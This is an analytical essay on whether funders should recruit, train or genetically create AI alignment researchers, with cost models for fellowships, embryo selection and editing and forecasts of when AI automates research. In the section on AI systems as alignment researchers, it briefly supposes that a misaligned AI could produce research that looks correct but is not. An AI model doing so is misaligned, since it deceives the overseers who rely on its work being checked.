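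For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used LinkedIn instead of surveys to track 647 people from nine fellowships, and found that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. But the count leaves out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have changed careers have less reason to mention it. Clay also judged what counted as safety work case by case, without a formal definition. About 4.5 percent worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams, so a small part of the training budget may have helped build more powerful models.

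About 11 percent of the alumni in Clay's data went on to do another fellowship, so a single programme's accounts would leave out part of the cost of training them. If two programmes each spend $40,800 on the same person and both count that person as a success, the total cost is $81,600 for one researcher.

### The cost of a researcher who would not otherwise have joined

Even a perfect record of where graduates work would not reveal how many researchers a programme had added. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and roughly 120 received offers. People who can get through that selection might well have entered the field without help. The cost per added researcher is:

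cost per added researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share who stay × share of those who would not have joined anyway)

Nobody has measured the last term for MATS, so the table assumes that 80 percent of fellows stay and shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

| Share of those staying who would not have joined anyway | At $40,800 per fellow | At $104,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $51,000 | $130,000 |
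| 50% | $102,000 | $260,000 |
| 25% | $204,000 | $520,000 |
| 10% | $510,000 | $1.3 million |

Comparing MATS fellows with applicants the programme narrowly rejected could show how many alignment researchers it adds. If 80 percent of fellows and 60 percent of those rejected applicants were working on alignment three years later, the programme would have added about 20 researchers for every 100 fellows. No programme publishes such a comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, found none with a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome.

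The most careful estimate is for a much cheaper programme, AI Safety Camp, which forms teams of newcomers around a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), which traced the careers of 101 participants in three online camps. Twenty-one of them first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded those who already had experience in AI or a related field, which left eight participants, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

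From this, Arb Research estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers because of the camp. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each added researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, most likely $12,000 to $30,000.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because some of the eight might have entered the field anyway, and a person can do alignment research without publishing it. Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and four of the 24 who answered considered the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for only those four of the 249 participants, the rate would be 1.6 percent and the cost per researcher would be $37,500 to $187,500.

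MATS and the camp also serve people at different stages, and some people attend the camp first and MATS later, so a funder can't simply choose the cheaper one. If the camp's 8 percent applied to MATS, an added researcher would cost about $510,000 at the lower cost per fellow (last row of the table). But MATS may do more for each person than a part-time project. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the program, though people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

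Training can also help people who would have joined the field anyway to join sooner or do better work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation would not exist without MATS, where Hobbhahn developed its research plans and met early staff. A few such cases could justify a programme's whole budget, even if most fellows would have joined the field without it.

Stipends may be a poor use of part of that budget. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. A programme without stipends would lose people who have rent to pay and no savings, but the response suggests that many newcomers are willing to give up pay for this work, at least for three months.

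### How long training takes

A fellowship lasts three or four months, and shorter courses can prepare people for one. ARENA, a London programme, teaches the engineering skills that alignment research requires in about five weeks. ARENA reports that the 29 participants in its early 2026 course estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken them 9.4 weeks. On the last day, 24 of them were applying for full-time safety jobs or planning to. ARENA's report has no data on what they did afterwards.

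Training is fast because people arrive with most of their education, which someone else has paid for. Seven of the participants had worked as software engineers for more than a year, and another seven had a technical doctorate or were studying for one. Sixty percent of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey had a master's degree or a doctorate.

The decision to change careers can take much longer than the course. Hobbhahn was given a book about the dangers of superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015, started safety research with a grant in 2022, and did MATS in 2023. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker tells this story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues that well-designed programmes reliably change what people work on. In 2023 the grantmaker's team asked 329 people in or near the field to name the four greatest influences on their careers.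 Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team funded, most often a university group.

The respondents knew that a funder was asking, and some came through the programmes under discussion, so 60 percent is probably too high. The answers also make it hard to divide the credit. If a university group, a careers adviser, a grant and a fellowship each helped the same person, dividing one programme's budget by its successful graduates leaves out most of the cost. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and nobody has published an estimate of how many researchers that money added.

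Spending more on training also cannot immediately replace people with years of experience at a frontier company, because training produces junior researchers. Those who do become that good will have the same outside options as other researchers at their level.

### Choosing among embryos

Intelligence enhancement aims to create people more capable than any a training programme could find. The most detailed survey of it is the overview of strong amplification methods by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt. The overview's target is seven standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205 on the usual scale (average 100, standard deviation 15), far beyond what the tests can measure.

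The overview compares the methods in a table of what Benson-Tilsen repeatedly calls "made-up numbers". Benson-Tilsen said, when asked, that they were predictions about a huge variety of complicated things and that only some had received much thought. The numbers are useful for seeing which methods an advocate prefers, but a funder could not base a budget on them.

Embryo selection is the only genetic method available to buy. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually has several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The couple then uses the embryo with the highest score.

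How much this can achieve depends on the accuracy of the score and the number of embryos:

expected gain in IQ = 15 × √(*R*² ÷ 2) × *m*

*R*² is the fraction of the differences in IQ among people that the score explains. The formula halves it because siblings differ from each other genetically less than strangers do. The last term, *m*, is how far the best of a group lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.5 for ten embryos and 2.5 for a hundred. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains 12 percent of the differences, which gives these results:

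| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain over the average embryo |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 IQ points |
| 10 | 5.7 IQ points |
| 100 | 9.2 IQ points |
| 1,000 | 11.9 IQ points |

Even these estimates of the gains are optimistic. Polygenic scores for intelligence partly reflect the family circumstances people grew up in, so they predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers. Some embryos also fail to develop after transfer, so the couple may have to use the second or third best.

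"Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility" (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the weaker polygenic scores of the time. It also tested the method for height in large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

Companies advertise larger IQ gains. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and that its managers spoke of gains above six points. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that screening that includes IQ cost about $6,000 at Nucleus Genomics and up to $50,000 at Herasight. IVF costs extra. The claimed gains are predictions that can't be checked yet, because the children are too young for their adult abilities to be measured.

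Six IQ points is 0.4 standard deviations, about a seventeenth of what Benson-Tilsen wants. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 100 adds less than three points. A funder that paid for embryo selection would get children slightly more able than their siblings, and most of those children would never consider alignment research.

### Repeated selection and editing

Larger gains require combining good variants from many embryos or cells. In ordinary reproduction, each round of this takes a generation. Iterated selection would carry out these rounds in a laboratory. Scientists would make cells go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's genes and passes on half of them. They would read the DNA of the resulting cells, combine the best, and repeat this several times before making an embryo.

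Benson-Tilsen thinks that this could raise a cell's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000 and in a few months, once somebody has developed the technique. IQ would rise by much less than the score, because the score predicts it imperfectly. A score that explains 12 percent of the differences has a correlation with IQ of about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to a third:

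10 standard deviations × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points

This is less than half the stated goal. Reaching seven standard deviations with the same amount of selection would require a score that explains about 49 percent of the differences in IQ, four times as much as the one Benson-Tilsen cites. Starting with exceptionally able parents would close part of the gap.

Ordinary recruiting can also reach people with an IQ of 150. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 2,300 scores that high, or roughly 3.5 million people worldwide. A 50-point gain would therefore produce people who substitute for existing talent, as in the modest version of the argument, but not the people Benson-Tilsen believes the problem requires.

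Both figures also depend on the assumption that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond the range scientists have measured. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher writing about enhancement in November 2025, warns that there are very few people at the extremes to learn from. Variants that each help a little might interfere with one another when combined in large numbers, and strong selection on an imperfect score can favour the score's errors.

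Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of a cell that becomes one, so that every cell in the resulting person carries the change. It could insert chosen variants directly instead of relying on chance to combine them. But because each variant has a small effect, a large gain would take many edits, and editing tools sometimes damage DNA or cut it in the wrong place. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos, after trying to change a single gene to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

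Benson-Tilsen expects the editing and selection to be the easier part. The main obstacle is the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Cells grown in a dish lack the right marks, which sperm and eggs acquire as they mature. A cell with the wrong marks won't develop into a healthy baby, however good its genome, and scientists don't yet know how to correct the marks reliably. Some proposals would avoid this problem by taking chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or embryos, which already have the right marks.

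### The $100,000 estimate

Millidge suggests that each enhanced person would cost about $100,000, roughly the price of IVF and surrogacy today. Millidge wanted to show what would be possible with the kind of money now spent on data centres. At that price per person, $1 trillion a year would pay for ten million births, about as many as China has each year.

The figure could be too low or too high, as Millidge acknowledges. The process would involve creating thousands or millions of embryos and sequencing their DNA, which no IVF clinic does. But much of this work might be automated, and the main expense today is paying a surrogate. Millidge hopes the errors cancel out but gives no reason to think they will.

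It also covers only the production of a baby by a method that already works, and excludes the research needed to develop that method. The research cost per person depends on how many people eventually use the method. If the research cost $1 billion, it would add $1 million per person over 1,000 births but only $10,000 over 100,000. A safety funder that wanted a small group of researchers would therefore pay a high research cost per person, unless ordinary parents also wanted the technology.

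Failures would add to the cost. Embryos may not develop, pregnancies may miscarry, and an unforeseen effect of the method could harm children who never consented to it. A responsible programme would need to spend years on animal studies and monitor the first children for a long time before expanding. It would also need money to care for anyone it had injured.

Upbringing and education are missing too. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend $233,610 to raise a child born in 2015 to age 17, before university fees. A funder might not have to pay this if the parents wanted a child anyway, but those parents would have no obligation to interest the child in alignment. If one in 20 of the children became an alignment researcher, even Millidge's $100,000 per child would come to $2 million per researcher.

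### Who is paying for enhancement

Current funding in the area is small by AI standards, and most of it has medical aims. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a company researching embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, had raised $30 million. Its backers included Sam Altman and Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, raised $650 million in June 2025.

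The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for enhancement, at most $4 million for 2026, is smaller still. Benson-Tilsen says that several projects could use more money and that a very rich donor could start others. A donor might speed up the research cheaply by paying for a neglected step, such as correcting the marks on laboratory-grown cells, while fertility companies and medical funders paid for the rest. Investors have a reason to finish the research because it would also help infertile couples.

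Law is another constraint, and donations to research would not remove it. Many countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos, and since the end of 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start one. Benson-Tilsen calls germline engineering the most politically contentious route.

### The delay

Someone born by any of these methods needs 20 to 25 years to grow up and learn enough to do research. A child conceived by embryo selection at the end of 2026 would reach 20 in 2047 and 25 in 2052. Exceptional ability might shorten that time a little, but Millidge notes that most of the famous prodigies did their first major work in their twenties.

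The more powerful methods still have to be developed. Millidge's version requires making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, which scientists had done in mice but not in humans when the essay appeared. It also requires artificial wombs, and none had yet carried an animal from fertilisation to birth. Millidge expects 15 to 30 years before wide use, then at least 20 for the children to grow up, or about 40 to 50 years in total. Benson-Tilsen's plan needs no artificial wombs and could start sooner on a small scale, but the children would take just as long to grow up.

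The wait also slows down learning. An AI developer can train a model, find a fault and train another within months. Testing whether an enhanced group had become better researchers would take two decades, as would testing each correction to the method. Tests in childhood would give some earlier evidence, but IQ at seven only roughly predicts original work at 27.

Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, but a commenter on the overview, who worked on enhancement for several years before switching to alignment, thinks there isn't enough for even one generation.

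### Enhancing adults

Enhancing existing researchers would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A funder could also choose people who already work on alignment, and they could consent for themselves.

The closest equivalent to germline editing is to edit an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and an editing treatment would miss many cells. Scientists also lack a good way to deliver the editing machinery throughout the brain. Nobody has shown that the method raises a person's intelligence, and healthy researchers who joined the first trials would risk brain damage.

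Brain implants are further along, but they were developed for other purposes. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed people control a computer by thought. Benson-Tilsen doubts that linking a brain to a computer would improve creative problem-solving much, because nobody knows how to write software that does something useful with a thinking brain's signals. The overview instead proposes wiring distant parts of one brain together, which would probably take more than a million connections, about a thousand times as many as Neuralink's implant. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so adding more would be dangerous.

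Connecting two people's brains might need only tens of thousands of connections, and Benson-Tilsen expects that to be feasible fairly soon. No one knows whether two researchers with connected brains would think better than two researchers talking. The former enhancement researcher who commented on the overview is more optimistic about implants than Benson-Tilsen, and points out that human trials have so far involved only the brain areas that handle sensation and movement, which matter least for intelligence.

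## Calculating when creating talent beats recruiting it

A funder can compare recruiting researchers with developing new ones by the cost of an effective researcher-year, meaning one year of work by a typical alignment researcher. Someone who is three times as productive supplies three effective researcher-years each year. When top pay is high, the cost of developing new researchers matters very little, because AI companies can bid for them as soon as they are able to work.

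### A simple model

For a person who can start now, the cost is:

cost of recruiting = *w* ÷ *a*

Here *w* is yearly pay and *a* is the person's productivity relative to a typical researcher. A star who earns $10 million a year and does the work of four typical researchers costs $2.5 million per effective researcher-year.

Creating a researcher involves more unknowns:

cost of creating = (*c* ÷ (*p* × *L*) + *v*) ÷ (*b* × *S*)

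- *c* is the cost of each attempt.
- *p* is the chance that an attempt produces an alignment researcher.
- *L* is the number of years the person works.
- *v* is their yearly pay once they start.
- *b* is their productivity relative to a typical researcher.
- *S* is the chance that human alignment research still matters when they are ready.

The formula spreads the cost of creating a researcher over their career, adds yearly pay, and divides the total by the amount of useful work the funder can expect.

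Suppose that the recruit and the created person would each be paid $10 million a year, and that the recruit has typical productivity, so *a* is 1. Creating a person costs $100,000, which is Millidge's estimate for an enhanced child. Suppose also that every attempt succeeds, that the person works for 30 years, and that the work has a 10 percent chance of still mattering by then.

cost of recruiting = $10 million

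cost of creating = ($100,000 ÷ 30 + $10 million) ÷ (*b* × 0.1) ≈ $100 million ÷ *b*

Creating talent is cheaper than recruiting it only if the new person is more than about 10 times as productive as the recruit. The $100,000 hardly affects this result, since it comes to only $3,333 per year of work. Even if creating talent cost nothing, *b* would still have to exceed 10.

### Ordinary pay and trained newcomers

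At $300,000 a year on both sides, the threshold is 10.1, almost the same as before. The low value of *S* accounts for nearly all of the threshold in both cases.

A trained newcomer could be ready in about two years, so *S* might be 0.8. If only a tenth of the MATS fellows who stay in the field would not have joined without the program, each added researcher costs about $510,000 (*c* ÷ *p*), or $51,000 a year over a ten-year career.

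| Created researcher | Yearly pay on both sides | Creation cost per working year | *S* | Productivity needed to beat recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced person | $10 million | $3,333 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Enhanced person | $300,000 | $3,333 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Trained newcomer | $10 million | $51,000 | 0.8 | 1.26 |
| Trained newcomer | $300,000 | $51,000 | 0.8 | 1.46 |

A nonprofit that can hire an experienced researcher for $300,000 should do so, because a newcomer would have to be 1.46 times as productive to be worth training instead, which is unlikely. But the nonprofit may run out of experienced candidates at that salary. If the next one works at a frontier company and wants $1 million, a newcomer paid $300,000 is the better choice if they are more than 44 percent as productive. Training therefore looks best when a funder has already hired the experienced people who will accept nonprofit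 pay.

### Research costs and discounting

The $100,000 figure for an enhanced child excludes research costs. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the sequel to tsvibt's case for enhancement, guesses that spending $200 million to $1 billion might make a powerful method technically possible within five or ten years.

Suppose the research costs $1 billion, 1,000 children are born, and one in 20 becomes an alignment researcher. Each child costs $1.1 million, and each working year of an alignment researcher costs $733,000 before pay. The productivity threshold rises only from 10 to 10.7 if researchers are paid $10 million a year, but to 34 if they are paid $300,000.

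One in 20 may also be optimistic. Another commenter on the same post observes that millions of people have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on the risks of AI. If only one enhanced person in 10,000 did so, each working year would cost $33 million even at the original $100,000 per person, more than three times a $10 million salary. Children whose parents sought out enhancement might take more interest in the subject, but nobody can measure that yet.

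Discounting favors creating talent, because the funder pays most of the cost decades later and can invest the money until then. A child conceived through embryo selection now might start work in 22 years. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, a funder would need to invest $3.4 million today to pay a $10 million salary then, which lowers the threshold from 10 to 3.4. But pay may grow too. The real earnings of the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose by about 6 percent a year between 2001 and 2021. If that continued, pay growth would outpace the investment return and raise the threshold to about 12.

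The formula also treats money saved for salaries as lost if the research stops mattering. That is reasonable for a funder who cares only about alignment, since $10 million saved for 2049 can't hire anyone in 2027. A funder who would happily give the savings to a malaria charity should apply *S* to the cost of creation alone:

cost of creating = (*c* ÷ (*p* × *L* × *S*) + *v*) ÷ *b*

In the $10 million case, the threshold then falls from 10 to 1.003, so how much a funder should worry about *S* depends on whether it has other good uses for the money.

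### Companies can bid for created talent too

Raising pay from $300,000 to $10 million makes recruiting 33 times as expensive, and in the model it also multiplies the cost of creating an enhanced researcher by 33. This undermines the last step of the argument from Meta's offers, that high prices for existing talent make creating new talent a better investment. If companies are still paying such prices in 2049, a funder who can't afford the people Meta wants now won't be able to afford equally valuable people then either.

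Greater ability doesn't solve the problem if pay rises with it. Suppose companies pay $10 million for a typical recruit and $100 million for someone ten times as productive. The cost of creating that person is then:

($3,333 + $100 million) ÷ (10 × 0.1) ≈ $100 million per effective researcher-year

Someone 100 times as productive would be paid $1 billion a year and would cost the same $100 million per effective researcher-year. Under this assumption, creating talent is never cheaper than recruiting it, however productive the person is. A funder who can spend unused savings elsewhere does better, but still pays slightly more than it would for a recruit.

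High pay is also most likely in the futures where the investment would otherwise succeed. If people are still doing important alignment research in 2049, AI probably hasn't replaced human researchers, and companies will still be competing for them.

### How creation could still win

A larger supply of researchers could lower pay. Suppose 10,000 people compete for the best-paid AI research jobs at $10 million a year, and adding another 1,000 reduces pay by 10 percent. A charitable funder employing 250 of the original 10,000 would save $250 million a year, while companies employing the other 9,750 would save $9.75 billion. Companies therefore have much more reason than charities to pay for a larger supply. Adding only a few dozen researchers would hardly affect pay.

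Created researchers might also be more committed to alignment. If that meant they would work for $300,000 when recruits cost $10 million, creating an enhanced researcher would cost less per unit of output even if the researcher were only a third as productive as a recruit. A trained newcomer on the same salary would need less than a twentieth of a recruit's productivity to be the cheaper option.

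This is the strongest financial case for creation, but it depends on commitment, and funders can look for commitment among people who already exist. Applicants to a training programme have shown at least an interest in the work. Nobody knows what an embryo will grow up to care about, and it would be wrong to raise a child to serve a funder's cause. *New cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post in favour of creation, calls for a "motivational firewall" between hopes of reducing AI risk and the choices offered to parents, so that nobody uses those hopes to pressure people about having children.

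Finally, created people might be able to do things no living person can do at any salary. The funder would then have no recruiting cost to compare against and would have to decide whether the work was worth the price. With pay of $10 million and *S* at 0.1, a year of relevant work would cost about $100 million, which might be a bargain if the person could solve alignment.

But embryo selection can't produce such people, and the methods that might do so will take the longest to develop. If developing them delays the first researchers by another eight years, *S* might fall to about 0.04, and a year of relevant work would cost about $240 million.

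### How long human research will matter

Human alignment research could stop mattering because someone solves the problem, because AI systems do the work better, or because people lose control of AI. Forecasts of these events differ widely, so the table shows *S* after two years (a trained newcomer), 22 years (a child conceived now) and 30 years (a child conceived by a method that takes eight years to develop) for each of three constant yearly chances that human research stops mattering.

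| Chance each year | *S* after 2 years | *S* after 22 years | *S* after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If both are paid equally, an enhanced researcher would need to be roughly 1 ÷ *S* times as productive as a recruit. For someone conceived now, that is about three times as productive at a 5 percent yearly chance and more than 100 times at 20 percent.

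Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the more sceptical forecasters. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and a 10 to 20 percent chance of runaway improvement in AI within three years. A constant 5 percent yearly chance fits both numbers well, since it implies a median of just under 14 years and a 14 percent chance within three. *S* is therefore only about a third for a child conceived now, even on Erdil's view.

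Others expect change much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, thinks AI is more likely than not to surpass human experts before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind during 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

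Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, is at least as worried. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk that AI takes over within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He also said the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026).

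A constant yearly chance doesn't describe such views well. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and doesn't see it would presumably conclude that progress was slower than they had thought and be less confident of it arriving the following year. Combining two possibilities makes more sense. A person might give a 70 percent chance that human research stops mattering within five years, and a 30 percent chance that Erdil is right about the pace. Then *S* after 22 years is 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.1. The first worked example uses this value, which suits someone who is fairly confident of short timelines but not certain.

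Much of the recent evidence for short timelines comes from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for two years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold, to 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A newcomer who started training today might find by then that AI could do most of the job.

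The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

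A steady doubling time doesn't guarantee that every doubling is the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks become steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

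Benchmarks may also overstate AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with AI companies' internal figures for the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. More importantly, Naam finds that the gap is growing, because task lengths on OpenAI's real work have increased much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, *S* is higher than METR's trend suggests.

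### AI systems as alignment researchers

Using AI systems to do alignment research is an alternative to both recruiting and creating talent. AI already speeds up work at frontier companies. METR spent three months studying Anthropic and, according to Patel, concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

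Patel reports that by the end of August 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were using more than $7,000 of coding agents per person per day, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would cost $1.75 million. If this doubled a typical alignment researcher's output, the funder would be paying $1.75 million for the equivalent of one extra researcher-year. That is much cheaper than a $10 million recruit but almost six times as expensive as a $300,000 one.

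If the same spending doubled the output of someone who did the work of four people, each extra researcher-year would cost about $440,000. AI may therefore make the best existing researchers more valuable for now. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments within a few years, without becoming dramatically different in nature. In that case, good ideas would be worth more than good execution, and human researchers would matter for longer.

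How much alignment research AI can take over depends on how easily someone can check the results. Patel argues that AI research suits current models because companies can measure whether a new method works, even if nobody has a theory of why. AI's success in mathematics, including solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, also came mostly on questions that people had already stated precisely. Some alignment work also has precise questions and measurable results, such as testing whether a change in training makes a model cheat less often on a set of programming tasks.

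Models do worse at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a common job in alignment, and some of the field's hardest problems are philosophical, so these results suggest AI will replace some alignment researchers much later than others. A funder recruiting mathematicians should probably look for people who are good at choosing and defining problems, since AI can increasingly write the proofs.

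AI research could be fully automated without leading straight to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it down. After such automation, human alignment researchers could lose most of their value even without a catastrophe.

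Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. But a misaligned system might produce research that looks right and isn't, so somebody has to check it. Experienced people would be extremely valuable while AI systems are doing this research. If that period comes in the next few years, recruits and some trained newcomers could help, but enhanced children could not.

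### The advocates' reply on timing

Advocates of enhancement accept much of this. *FAQ*, an essay defending reprogenetics (technology that lets parents choose or change their future children's genes), concedes that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if superhuman general AI arrived within 15 years. But it questions whether anyone should be more than 80 percent sure that such AI will arrive by then. It argues that current models mostly reproduce human knowledge from their training data and are still much worse than people at forming new concepts.

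The essay also argues that a pause in AI development would need something to follow it. Governments might stop the largest training runs, but small groups could go on looking for better methods until somebody found a dangerous one. Smarter people could use the extra time to solve alignment or find a way to maintain the ban. If there is a 20 percent chance of a pause lasting decades, and *S* is otherwise 0.1, then:

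*S* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

An enhanced researcher would then have to be 3.6 times as productive as a recruit instead of 10 times. Christiano also wants a pause, but a much more limited one, in which companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. A pause of a year or two would help trained newcomers and do almost nothing for enhanced children.

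The advocates' other argument is about bringing the technology forward. Suppose that enhanced people would end the danger from AI 40 years from now instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that a catastrophe would otherwise have come between those dates. If dangerous AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, this is:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points

At 10 percent a year, the benefit is about 1 percentage point, which would still be enormous. But this assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a 10 percent chance of success, the benefit would be 0.5 or 0.1 points. If gaining those ten years took $1 billion of research, the same money would pay for 3,300 researcher-years today at $300,000 each, so the funder would have to decide which use of the money was more likely to prevent a disaster.

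This argument avoids the problem of companies bidding for created talent, because the funder would pay only to develop the technology, not to employ the people it produced. It also depends on how few people work on enhancement. *FAQ* asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate enhancement. The first few million dollars could do far more good than the average for the whole programme suggests. That supports a small research grant much more than it supports spending billions.

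*FAQ* is pessimistic about enhancing adults instead. Scientists can study people already alive to learn which genes affect intelligence, but they have no comparable data on treatments for adult brains. They would have to try one treatment after another and wait months or years for each result. The author expects this to take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### The risk of speeding up AI

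In the model so far, an enhanced person who doesn't work on alignment is a harmless failure. But some of these people might build more powerful AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that frontier research may be especially good at recruiting enhanced people because it offers money and status. It also predicts that enhancement will be open to everyone, since limiting it to people with good intentions would be impractical and unfair.

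The same post gives reasons why extra intelligence might help AI development more than alignment. Developers can try many ideas at once, see quickly which ones work, and often combine new training methods with older ones. Alignment researchers may have to understand a long series of failed approaches before they can contribute, and many of the problems they worry about will appear only in future systems. Their work may also depend more on patience and good judgment, which a method for raising IQ might not improve.

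Suppose that out of 100 enhanced people, five work on alignment and ten build frontier models. If a year of building those models does half as much harm as a year of alignment research does good, enhancement has no net benefit. If it does more harm than that, funding enhancement makes the problem worse, however cheap the technology is.

In part 1 of the series, tsvibt gives some reasons for optimism. People who understand AI better may be more likely to see that it could kill them, and a large group of obviously brilliant critics would be hard for developers to dismiss. Developers may also have no chance to learn from a failed first attempt at superintelligence, which makes careful theoretical work more important. But part 2 points out that frontier companies have kept attracting talented people despite years of public warnings.

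Training programmes carry a similar risk, but the evidence is more reassuring. In Clay's data on fellowship alumni, about 18 people worked in AI safety for each one at a frontier company outside the safety teams. If the programmes influenced both groups equally, a year of that company work would have to do about 18 times as much harm as a year of safety work does good to cancel out the benefit. Programmes can also choose applicants who already care about the problem.
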